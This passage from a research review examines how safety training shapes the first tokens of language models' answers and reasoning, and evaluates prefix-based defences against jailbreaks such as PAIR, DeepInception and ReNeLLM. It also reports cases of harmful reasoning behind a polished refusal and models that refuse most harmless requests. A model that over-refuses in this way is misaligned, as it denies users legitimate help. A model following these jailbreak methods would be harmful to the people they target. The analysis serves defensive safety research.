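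The counts are of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the assistant does. At the earliest positions there were about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones, falling to about 35 and 25 after the fifteenth token. Bach and colleagues treat these tokens as signs of incomplete learning, but a harmful word that training had successfully suppressed would also be counted, because its probability would be lower in the assistant. The most frequent base-favored tokens were mainly formatting, such as line breaks, brackets and the token that ends a turn. The counts also compare a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 assistant, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

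Their intervention is more informative. At each step of generation, they lowered the assistant's scores for tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of an attack that supplies four harmful tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method exaggerates existing differences between the models, so it would not have helped if safety training had left no trace after the fourth token. The remaining divergence of about 0.5 therefore probably includes a preference for refusing that is too weak to prevail without the intervention. This supports the description of late positions as partly trained, whatever the reason.

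### Models that decide later

These explanations predict different results for a model whose first few words don't determine whether it refuses. If a token's position weakens its gradient, as Bach and colleagues propose, safety training should still change the first tokens most. If the size of the change depends instead on whether a token is surprising or affects the harm, the largest changes should move to the later tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

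*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a test of such a model, which writes an assessment, then a token that commits it to a decision, and then its reply. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision token rather than at the first few tokens, and gradually disappeared afterward. The researchers could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision, so the token does steer what follows.

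This result favors the explanations of Lyu and colleagues and of Young over one based on position alone. It is not conclusive, because the training also taught the model to write assessments. Some of the divergence before the decision must come from learning that format, and KL divergence can't separate that part from the rest.

Divergence can also stay high for much longer. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for reasoning models, with rewards that can be checked automatically. On safety requests, the divergence from the original model remained high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general requests it stayed very low, so the training probably didn't just change the model's style everywhere. A possible reason, based on Young's analysis, is that when a model reasons about a request before answering, many more of its tokens can still affect whether the answer will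 be harmful.

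## A safety sentence at the start of a model's reasoning

The first words of a reasoning model open its reasoning, and the answer comes later, sometimes after thousands of tokens. For a request x, reasoning r and answer y, the probability of the whole output is

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

When an assistant that answers without reasoning first opens with "I cannot", it has almost finished refusing. A few words at the start of a model's reasoning come long before the answer, and much of their influence has to pass through the reasoning in between. Researchers therefore had to test again whether such a short opening makes harmful answers less likely.

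Most of these tests use the open models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, especially a 7B model from the Qwen family and an 8B model from the Llama family. Both comply with many harmful requests, so there are many harmful responses that an opening safety sentence could prevent.

### Training a model to write one sentence

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained these two models to begin their reasoning on harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first". The training loss covered only this sentence, which they count as eight tokens, and the models continued from it without further guidance. The 7B model trained on 400 harmful requests. The 8B model trained on 40 harmful requests and, to preserve its reasoning, 40 math problems with solutions. Training took 4.1 and 1.5 minutes respectively, compared with more than seven hours for each of two standard methods.

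This is shallow safety alignment on purpose. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, harm | 49.2 | 10.4 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails, harm | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 7.7 |
| PAIR, successful attacks | 66.3 | 27.5 | 95.0 | 26.3 |
| MATH500, correct answers | 94.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2024, correct answers | 46.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

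PAIR is a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies or the attempts run out. MATH500 and AIME are sets of math problems.

The 0.0 on StrongReject is less certain than it looks because Jeung and colleagues used only 60 of the benchmark's requests, and a model with a true rate of a few percent could easily give no harmful answers in a sample that small. The figures are probably average scores, not shares of harmful answers, since 49.2% of 60 is not a whole number. GPT-4o graded the answers on refusal, specificity and how convincing they were. The BeaverTails results are more reliable because they come from 1,000 requests.

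Jeung and colleagues describe the method as preserving reasoning, which is nearly true of the 7B model's math scores. The 8B model, however, lost 6.4 points on MATH500, slightly more than with either of the standard methods. It did much better on AIME than with those methods, with a drop equivalent to one problem on a test of only 30.

The trained 8B model also wrote the sentence again later in its reasoning. The sentence appeared 0.22 times per problem on MATH500, 1.71 times per request on StrongReject and more than eight times under PAIR. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model checking itself whenever its reasoning drifts toward harm. The pattern fits that reading, but language models also tend to repeat phrases already in their text. The counts alone don't show that the later copies made the answers safer.

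### Sentences that announce a decision

Jeung and colleagues trained the same 8B model to write two other sentences, both of which come closer to a refusal:

| Trained opening | BeaverTails, harm | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 90.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0 | 75.8 | 36.7 |

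The more explicit sentences reduced harm further but made the math scores much worse. In the published example, the model wrote them in response to a problem about exchange rates and then stopped without solving it. With the milder sentence, it solved the problem.

All three versions can appear on harmless requests, so it matters what the model can still do afterward. "Let's think about safety first" leaves open whether the model will comply or refuse. Other openings that state no decision would help to separate the effect of tone from that of refusal in ordinary assistants. But this sentence mentions safety, so it isn't purely stylistic, and its success is little evidence of whether courtesy alone would help.

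### Supplying the sentence without training

The sentence also works when the experimenter simply supplies it. Jeung and colleagues tried this on five of DeepSeek's models, with these StrongReject scores:

| Model | No sentence | Sentence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.9 | 34.6 |
| 7B | 49.2 | 14.8 |
| 8B | 37.3 | 9.8 |
| 14B | 31.7 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 19.8 | 7.3 |

The smallest model had the smallest reduction, a third, compared with 63 to 74% in the others. It may be worse at working out how safety considerations apply to a particular request.

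A similar sentence at the end of the reasoning, "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety", helped much less. Harm was 30.4 points higher in the 7B model and 18.1 points higher in the 8B model than with the sentence at the start. If the conditions otherwise matched those in the table, the late sentence lowered harm by only about 4 points in the 7B model and 9 in the 8B model. This may be because the reasoning already contains most of a harmful answer by that stage, though the different wording may also have contributed.

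Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested shorter openings on the 7B and 8B models. They supplied each one as the first text of the reasoning and had Llama-Guard-3 judge the answers to StrongReject. The harmfulness rates, in percent, were:

| Supplied opening | Tokens | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| "Safety" | 1 | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| "Safety first" | 2 | 22.7 | 3.8 |
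| "Safety first." | 3 | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| "Think safety first." | 4 | 27.8 | 8.3 |
| "Please think safety first." | 5 | 15.7 | 7.3 |
| "Let's think safety first." | 6 | 25.9 | 9.9 |
| "Let's think about safety." | 7 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 8 | 24.6 | 10.5 |

The single word "Safety" worked better than the full sentence in both models, so length doesn't explain why these openings work. This helps in interpreting the earlier tests of refusal openings on base models, where the most effective opening was also the longest.

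The table also shows that adding "Please" to "Think safety first." reduced the 7B model's harmful answers from 87 to 49 out of 313, a difference too large to explain by sampling chance. In the 8B model, they fell only from 26 to 23. The comparison wasn't designed to test politeness, and a single pair of phrases can't show that politeness has an effect, especially since other small wording changes moved the 7B model's results by several points. The "Please" is also part of the model's reasoning and isn't addressed to the user.

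All eight openings mention safety, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the word "safety" and how much from replacing the model's usual first word. Testing a neutral opening such as "First" would separate the two effects.

### "Okay" before a refusal

When Yang and colleagues sampled many responses to harmful requests, the vast majority began with an agreeable "Okay" or "Alright", including those in which the model eventually refused. In the last layer of the 8B model, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, so the "I" of "I'm sorry" had almost none.

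The first word of a model's reasoning is almost no help in predicting whether it will refuse, unlike the first word of an ordinary assistant's response. If a model opens with "Okay" or "Alright" practically every time, then P(harm | x, s) for those openings is nearly equal to P(harm | x), which is about 37% for the 8B model on StrongReject. Replacing such an opening with "Safety" can still change whether the answer is harmful.

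"Okay" may be a signal to start reasoning rather than a sign of consent. That would fit the Olmo-3 experiment, where the word's effect on math scores came from the training data. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each word of a request contributed to the model's "Okay". In a request for a detailed tutorial on making a bomb, "Write", "detailed" and "tutorial" contributed far more than "bomb". On average, the strongest instruction word contributed 3.5 times as much as the strongest harmful word when the model went on to give a harmful answer, and 3.3 times as much when it went on to refuse. This focus on the task may explain "Okay", but it probably doesn't explain which answers turn harmful, because the two ratios are so close.

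A test by Jeung and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tried to provoke harmful answers by starting the reasoning with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". On BeaverTails requests, this attack succeeded 26.2% of the time on the 7B model and 18.1% on the 8B model. Without the sentence, they found harmful answers 41.4% and 36.2% of the time. The two tests may have used different scoring, so the lower rates don't establish that the agreeable sentence made the models safer. But it evidently added little to openings that were already agreeable.

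### The refusal signal at the first token

Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a reason why so much depends on the first token. They used a refusal direction, the pattern in a model's internal state that goes with refusing, but computed it differently from Kissane and colleagues:

1. They paired harmful requests with harmless versions that changed as few words as possible. For example, a tutorial on making a bomb became a tutorial on building a model.
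2. With these pairs, they identified 200 attention heads that contribute most to refusal in an ordinary assistant from the same family. Attention heads are components that carry information between token positions.
3. They switched those heads off and recorded how the assistant's internal state changed at each layer. Reversing the average change gave that layer's refusal direction.

Directions taken from an assistant model also worked in a related reasoning model. Steering the 8B reasoning model along these directions lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 45% to 21%, and steering it the opposite way raised the rate to 75%. For the 7B model, the same two interventions lowered the rate from 59% to 27% and raised it to 87%.

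For each token position t, they then measured the strength of the refusal signal as

Sₜ = (1/L) × Σₗ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

where L is the number of layers, hₗ,ₜ is the internal state at layer l and vₗ is the refusal direction there. While the models read a harmful request, the signal in the reasoning model stayed fairly close to the signal in the assistant. At the first generated token it dropped sharply in the reasoning model and stayed high in the assistant. Yang and colleagues call the drop onset refusal collapse.

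To compare models, the researchers measured how much the gap between the assistant's signal and the reasoning model's widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one, then divided that increase by the average size of the four signals. For example, if the assistant's signal stays at 10 while the reasoning model's falls from 8 to 2, the gap widens by 6, from 2 to 8. The average signal is 7.5, so the result is 6 / 7.5, or 80%. Over 100 harmful requests, the actual averages were 189% for the 8B model, 100% for a 14B model and 20% for the 7B model.

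These figures make it hard to treat the drop as the main cause of unsafe answers. The 7B model had by far the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the 8B model. The 8B model's signal also fell noticeably on harmless requests. An assistant that begins a refusal with "I" is likely to be in a different state from a model that has just written "Okay", so the drop may partly reflect the difference in first words.

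Adding the refusal direction only at the first generated token cut the harmfulness rate to 15.0% in the 7B model and 7.3% in the 8B model. This is good evidence that a brief change at that position can affect the whole response. It doesn't establish that the natural drop made the original answers harmful, since a push toward refusal could help whether or not the drop was the cause.

Other papers place the decision to refuse or comply at different points. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models that keep a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning, then lose it at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The paper measures this signal with a trained probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the choice is already strongly encoded when the reasoning starts, and that later thinking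 often has limited influence on it.

The methods and models differ, so these results don't contradict each other outright. One reported drop occurs as the model moves from the request to the reasoning, and the other as it moves from the reasoning to the answer. A measure of refusal might shift when the kind of text changes, even if the eventual outcome doesn't.

### A learned token in place of a word

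A model represents each token as a list of numbers. If one word is enough, a list that matches no word in the vocabulary might work better. Yang and colleagues trained such a list on 1,000 examples, starting from the one for "Safety" and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The result, SafeToken, has 4,096 numbers for the 8B model. They place it immediately after the user's request, where the reasoning would begin.

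SafeToken lowered the harmfulness rate on StrongReject from 37.3% to 2.2% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 4.8% in the 7B model. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the prompt gave rates of 41.9% and 64.9%, both higher than with no token.

Position mattered a lot for this method, but it probably matters less in general than the contrast suggests, because the same training settings may suit one position and not the other. Ordinary instructions at the start of a prompt can help. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), adding a safety instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made all three models tested substantially safer.

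SafeToken was weaker against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, it reduced the 8B model's harmfulness rate from 50.8% to 23.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak stops the model from recognizing the request as harmful, which leaves little awareness of risk for the token to preserve.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Math problems hardly ever look dangerous, so math scores can't show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that merely sound harmful. Yang and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which contains many such requests. The table gives the harmfulness rate on StrongReject, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, in percent:

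| Method | 8B | 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 / 5.2 | 49.2 / 13.2 | 5.8 / 1.6 |
| Safety sentence supplied | 10.5 / 22.4 | 24.6 / 38.0 | 0.3 / 6.0 |
| Trained to write the sentence (SafePath) | 2.6 / 74.8 | 6.4 / 54.8 | 1.9 / 9.2 |
| SafeToken | 2.2 / 11.6 | 4.8 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 11.2 |

The XSTest figure is almost certainly the share of safe requests that the model refused, although the paper leaves open whether it also counts compliance with harmful requests, because the judge it describes checks for both errors. Of XSTest's 450 requests, 250 are safe, and every reported value corresponds to a whole number out of 250. For the 8B model, 5.2% is 13 requests, 22.4% is 56 and 74.8% is 187. Out of all 450 requests, 5.2% would be 23.4, which is not a whole number.

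On that reading, the trained 8B model refused three quarters of the safe requests, which would make it nearly unusable for anyone asking about sensitive subjects. This problem was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, a newer model that was also far safer to begin with.

The table also shows that the training must have changed what the model writes after the safety sentence, even though the loss covered only the sentence itself. If the training had changed only P(s | x), the trained 8B model could at best have matched the untrained model with the sentence supplied every time, unless it had found an even safer opening. But it gave 8 harmful answers instead of 33, and refused 187 safe requests instead of 56.

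Training a model on refusals can make it refuse even more harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on refusals preceded by a fixed line of reasoning. Reminders in the prompt can also increase such refusals. The system prompt in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* raised GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 2.3% to 13.3%.

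### Where the measurements disagree

A third test of SafePath comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. The three sets of StrongReject results for the 7B model are as follows, in percent:

| Judge | No sentence | Sentence supplied | Trained to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a rubric (Jeung) | 49.2 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
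| Llama-Guard-3 (Yang) | 49.2 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chen) | 66.0 | – | 25.6 |

All three found that training reduced harm by between 61% and 87%, but their estimates of how much harm remains vary considerably. Differences in judges, samples and repeated training could all contribute to this variation.

The first two rows show the same rate without a safety sentence, and the corresponding figures for the 8B model are also identical, at 37.3%. This is odd, because Jeung and colleagues graded 60 requests with a rubric, while Yang and colleagues' percentages fit counts out of the full 313. It may be a coincidence, but the two baselines shouldn't count as strong independent confirmation of each other.

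The papers also differ on how much SafePath reduces a model's ability. For the 8B model, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.9% to 58.2%, and that the model solved 7 AIME problems instead of 12. Jeung and colleagues found no loss on MMLU and only one fewer AIME problem solved.

### Deciding before the reasoning begins

A more drastic option is to remove the reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with reasoning on and off, and then trained them to decide about safety before reasoning. GPT-4o-mini judged the harmfulness rates in this comparison (all figures in percent):

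| Model | StrongReject: on | Off | On, after training | AIME 2024: on | Off | On, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 50.0 | 19.3 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 32.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 47.3 |
| 14B | 53.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56.7 | 21.1 | 49.3 |

Without reasoning, the models were nearly always safe but much worse at math. Harm on StrongReject declined fairly steadily as Chen and colleagues shortened the reasoning from 1,024 tokens to a handful, but harm on WildJailbreak stayed high until the reasoning was extremely short.

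Jeung and colleagues had seen the same effect when they closed the reasoning immediately, which cut the 7B model's StrongReject score from 49.2% to 0.0%. The score still fell to 11.3% when they first inserted a remark that the model could answer "without thinking much", although the remark begins with "Okay" and sounds willing to help. This is likely because closing the reasoning puts the model at the start of an answer, where it can again use the refusal openings it learned in ordinary safety training.

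PreSafe, a method by Chen and colleagues, tries to transfer these safe decisions to the model with reasoning on. They take a safer model, such as the same model with reasoning off, record which requests it refuses, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. During training, an extra output computed from the reasoning model's internal state after the request has to match the classifier's prediction. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason about harmless ones as before. The finished model runs without the extra output.

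Training the 7B model only on the desired responses, including immediate refusals, reduced its harmfulness rate from 66.0% to 11.2% on StrongReject's plain requests, but only from 64.4% to 53.6% on WildJailbreak's disguised ones. With the extra output, the rates were 5.4% and 18.8%. Learning to open with a refusal was enough for most plain requests, but changing how the model represented the request before it wrote anything helped far more with disguised ones. This supports Yang and colleagues' suggestion that jailbreaks interfere with recognizing harm.

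PreSafe moderately increases over-refusal. The 7B model refused 11.4% of 500 ordinary harmless requests, up from 4.0%, and the 8B model refused 7.0%, up from 4.4%. These requests were less provocative than XSTest's, so the rates aren't comparable with SafePath's.

### Harmful reasoning before a polished refusal

All the harmfulness rates so far are meant to describe the final outcome of the response, but a safe final answer can follow unsafe reasoning. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, give an example from the model GLM-Z1-9B. A user asked how to poison someone's food. The model's reasoning covered types of poison and ways to avoid detection, and then the model declined in its answer and suggested contacting a crisis hotline. A refusal in the answer doesn't protect against unsafe reasoning that a user can see or that software stores or passes on.

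Li and colleagues tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 requests each. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). Reasoning or an answer counted as unsafe if it scored 4 or more on any principle. Li and colleagues call unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer a leak, and safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer an escape.

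Leaks ranged from 0.02% of responses for GPT-OSS-20B to 3.05% for DeepMath-Zero-7B, and were below 1% for 13 of the 15 models. Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answer for every model, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale.

These rates are low partly because most responses contained nothing unsafe. To measure how often a model recovers, we need to divide leaks by all cases of unsafe reasoning. On a separate set of about 2,000 requests from the same sources, DeepSeek's 7B model produced unsafe reasoning 354 times (about 18%). Its leak rate on the main set was 0.84%. If the two sets are similar, only about 5% of its unsafe reasoning ended in a safe answer. The same calculation gives about 6% for DeepSeek's 1.5B model and for MiMo-7B.

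*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Most of the frontier models tested rarely wrote harmful reasoning, but when the reasoning was harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. Autoregressive consistency seems to extend from the reasoning to the answer, which may be why a safety sentence works better before the reasoning than after it.

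Escapes are about as rare as leaks, occurring in 0.03 to 1.69% of responses. In one case, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. The reasoning covered the game's setting and sorted possible recipes into categories, and the judges rated none of it severe. The answer then listed real incendiary and explosive devices, with ingredients and assembly steps.

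## Defences that set the opening during generation

An ordinary chat model's first generated token begins its answer, so developers can influence the answer without retraining by changing how the software picks that token. Several defenses against jailbreaks do this.

The simplest defence would start every answer with a refusal, but the software can't distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, and base Olmo-3 refused most safe requests too when its answers opened with "I'm sorry". An opening added to every answer is useful only if the model goes on to refuse harmful requests and help with safe ones.

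### Making a refusal more likely

A jailbreak makes a refusal less likely but rarely impossible. In one attack on Vicuna-7B, a string of odd characters after the request gave "Sure" most of the probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the likely first tokens. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, raise the probability of such tokens as follows:

1. Collect the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. This copy is the "expert".
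2. At each of the first two steps of an answer, list the most probable tokens of both models, and extend the lists until they share at least five tokens.
3. Give each shared token the score p + α(p′ − p), where p is its probability in the original model, p′ is its probability in the expert, and α is 3. Rescale the scores and choose the next token from them.
4. From the third token on, let the original model write alone.

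With α = 3, the score equals 3p′ − 2p, which exaggerates any difference between the models. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.60 and 0.35. "Sure" scores 1.80 − 1.80 = 0 and "I" scores 1.05 − 0.10 = 0.95, so "I" scores higher even though both models gave "Sure" a higher probability. On a harmless request, the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, and if p′ = p, the score equals p.

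Across six jailbreaks, the method lowered Vicuna's average harm score from 4.3 to 1.2, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. It had little effect on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary instructions scored out of 10. Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 6.38 to 6.07.

Xu and colleagues also give success rates for the attacks, but these rely on phrase matching, which can misjudge responses that refuse first and then comply. They call such responses rare, but there were 31 among 250, or about one in eight. Success rates for the other 2024 and 2025 methods below also rely on phrase matching, so the judges' harm scores are the better guide.

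### Using the refusal as a test

In Prefix Guidance, Zhao and colleagues put a refusal opening on every answer, but the user sees the refusal only if the model gives a suitable reason for it:

1. Start the answer with a refusal opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" for Vicuna.
2. Let the model write 50 more tokens.
3. Have a small classifier read those tokens and decide whether they explain why the request is harmful.
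4. If they do, let the model finish the refusal. If they don't, discard the text and have the model answer the request again with no supplied opening.

The test works because Vicuna tends to give an unrelated excuse when the opening forces it to refuse a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on Vicuna's continuations of "I'm sorry" for 1,550 harmful and 1,550 ordinary instructions. They chose each model's opening by testing candidates on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and counting how often the model gave the wrong kind of reason. They selected "I'm sorry, but I cannot encourage anyone to" for Guanaco, another open chat model, and just "I" for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

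"How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but sounds dangerous. Vicuna might continue its refusal opening in either of these ways (both continuations are invented):

- "see which processes are running on your computer. Could you send me the process ID?" This excuse doesn't mention harm, so the classifier treats the request as harmless. The software discards the excuse and Vicuna answers again from the beginning. The user sees only instructions for stopping the program.
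- "help with killing, because violence is illegal and unethical." The classifier finds an explanation of harm, so Vicuna completes the refusal and the user gets no help.

The classifier receives only the continuation, so it can't detect when Vicuna has misinterpreted the request. We don't know how often this happens, because Zhao and colleagues used ordinary instructions both to train the classifier and to test the method on harmless requests.

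The opposite mistake returns a harmful request to an unprotected model. If the classifier catches a share f of the answers to a harmful request x, the overall probability of harm is

f × P(harm | x, refusal opening, caught) + (1 − f) × P(harm | x)

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 90% of the time on the unprotected model, the classifier catches 95% of its attempts, and 1% of the completed refusals turn harmful. The jailbreak's overall success rate is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 5.5%, and missed attempts account for 4.5 percentage points of that.

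Across five jailbreaks, the average harm score fell from 4.40 to 1.36 in Vicuna, from 1.47 to 1.06 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.92 to 2.32 in Guanaco. The Guanaco results also show that phrase matching can count harmful answers as refusals. Under DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in stories within stories, the phrase search counted only 12% of the attacks as successful, but the average harm score was 3.18. Even if all of those 12% scored 5, the answers counted as refusals would have averaged 2.9.

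On 800 ordinary instructions, Vicuna's average quality score dropped from 4.04 to 3.87 out of 5. A perfect classifier would have left the score almost unchanged, since every harmless request would get a normal answer on the second attempt. If each wrong refusal lowered an instruction's score by about three points, the drop would mean that roughly 6% of the instructions were wrongly refused. Llama-2-7B-Chat, with only "I" as its opening, scored slightly higher than before.

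### A single token that leaves the choice open

The success of "I" fits a pattern that Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, found in refusals. When Llama-2-7B-Chat refused harmful requests, its first token was always "I". They then attacked it with jailbreaks while it was running four different defenses, including SafeDecoding, and at least 98% of the refusals again began with "I". They call the first few tokens of a model's refusals "safety trigger tokens". Their method, D-STT, uses only the first:

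1. Collect 72 refusals from the model, two for each of 36 harmful requests, and count how often each first token occurs.
2. Start every new answer with a token drawn at random in proportion to those counts.
3. Let the model write the rest as usual.

Starting a response with "I" doesn't make it a refusal. When a user asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2-7B-Chat with D-STT began "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. The fixed first token prevents the response from opening with "Sure", which many jailbreaks aim for, and the model's training then determines whether "cannot" or something friendlier comes next.

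Longer trigger openings remove that choice. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, forcing one token lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 1.5% compared with no defense, two tokens by 11% and four by 24%. Forcing a second token did not reduce harm further, and forcing four tokens instead of one reduced it by only 3%. In the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, by contrast, more explicit refusal openings reduced harm considerably. A chat model may need only an opening that allows a refusal, because it has already had safety training, whereas a base model needs an opening that makes the refusal explicit.

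Gu and colleagues also attacked their own method by forbidding the words that had followed the trigger token in refusals, such as "cannot" and "apologize". Vicuna's harm score was 2.30 without D-STT and 1.00 with it, so the model evidently refused in other ways.

They also measured refusals of XSTest's 250 safe requests:

| Model | No defense | D-STT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.2% | 42.4% |
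| Vicuna-7B | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2% | 11.6% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that D-STT doesn't make models overcautious. That is reasonable for four of the five models, but Gemma refused 52 safe requests with D-STT, compared with 30 without it.

### How later tests rank the methods

The two 2024 methods are now mainly of historical interest. Gu and colleagues compared both with D-STT. Averaging their published harm scores over eight jailbreaks gives the first five rows below, where lower is better. The last two rows give the quality of ordinary answers, where higher is better:

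| | No defense | SafeDecoding | Prefix Guidance | D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, Vicuna-7B | 3.92 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Harm, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.86 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 1.60 |
| Harm, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.36 | – | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Harm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.02 | – | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Quality, Vicuna-7B | 4.03 | 3.66 | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Quality, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.11 | 3.56 | 3.78 | 4.05 |

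SafeDecoding has no scores for two of the newer models because it often made them end their answers immediately. D-STT ranks first in every row, but its lead on Llama-3.1 is negligible. On that model, Self-Reminder, which only adds a reminder about responsible behavior to the prompt, averaged 1.30, better than all the methods that set the opening.

D-STT's developers produced this ranking, and earlier results are a reason for some caution. For both SafeDecoding and Prefix Guidance, the smallest loss of answer quality was reported in the paper that introduced the method. Xu and colleagues, who introduced SafeDecoding, found that it lowered Vicuna's answer quality by 0.05 points, while Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 0.21 and Gu and colleagues measured 0.37. Prefix Guidance's developers measured a loss of 0.17, and Gu and colleagues measured 0.80. The studies did not all use the same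 scoring model, which may explain part of the differences.

All three methods had limited success against ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request and hides it in a task such as completing a story. Vicuna's harm score fell from 3.40 to 3.08 with SafeDecoding, 2.10 with D-STT and 1.94 with Prefix Guidance. If the model doesn't detect a harmful request hidden in the story, it tends to continue the opening as it would for a harmless request.

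### A greeting as the first word

One of Gu and colleagues' smaller experiments bears on whether courtesy alone reduces harm, which earlier studies of polite openings left untested. They replaced the trigger token with "Hi", chosen because either a refusal or an agreement can follow it, and measured harm on 50 prompts from the PAIR jailbreak:

| First token | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
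| The model's own choice | 4.64 | 1.28 |
| "Hi" | 3.46 | 1.12 |
| Safety trigger token | 1.34 | 1.00 |

In Vicuna, the greeting lowered the harm score by more than chance would easily explain, but by much less than the trigger token did. The greeting may have worked because it was friendly, or only because it replaced the opening that the attack requested. PAIR prompts can instruct the model to begin with "Sure, here is", and any other first word interferes with that instruction. Starting answers with a neutral word such as "The" would help to separate the two explanations.

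Courtesy can also be tested by making polite words more likely throughout a text. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, do this with base Llama models. They score each token for how typical it is of polite, neutral and impolite text, based on how often it appears in each. At every step, they take the model's 100 most probable tokens and favor the 50 with the highest scores for the desired style. Each favored token's probability rises about 4.5-fold relative to the others.

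GPT-4o recognized the intended level of politeness in 77.2% of the 8B model's texts, compared with 56.7% when the researchers only asked for it in the prompt. Base models follow instructions poorly, so prompting was a weak baseline. Randomly reassigning the scores among tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 36 points, so it mattered which tokens received which scores.

An and colleagues controlled toxicity in the same way, but in a separate experiment with a separate table of scores. They don't report whether making text more polite also makes it less toxic, or the reverse, and the tables don't settle the question. "You" has the highest score for toxic text and the fifth highest for polite text, and "I", "me", "your" and "like" are on both lists. Favoring polite words would therefore raise some tokens associated with toxicity, along with "Thanks" and "please".

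Even if politeness did reduce toxicity, that would be little evidence that it reduces harmful answers in the sense used so far. Toxicity here means offensive language, and polite instructions for making a bomb don't contain any offensive language.

### Writing a decision before the reply

A model can also learn to write an opening that depends on the request. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, trains a chat model to begin each turn with a line about the user's intent and a line containing COMPLY or REFUSE, followed by the reply. This resembles a safety sentence at the start of reasoning, but the decision is explicit and software can read it. The training works as follows:

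1. Instruct the model to write the assessment, the decision and the reply in that order.
2. Give it conversations in which a user works toward a harmful request over several turns, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations.
3. Have it generate 16 versions of each conversation, and reward those in which the last turn has the right decision and a reply after it.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded last turns more likely.

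Because the researchers already know which conversations are harmful, they can check the decision with a simple rule and don't need a judge during training. They tested the models on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and on the safe requests of XSTest and a similar set called XSB. The table shows the average share of safe answers to the attacks and the shares of safe requests refused, in percent:

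| Model | Version | Safe answers to attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
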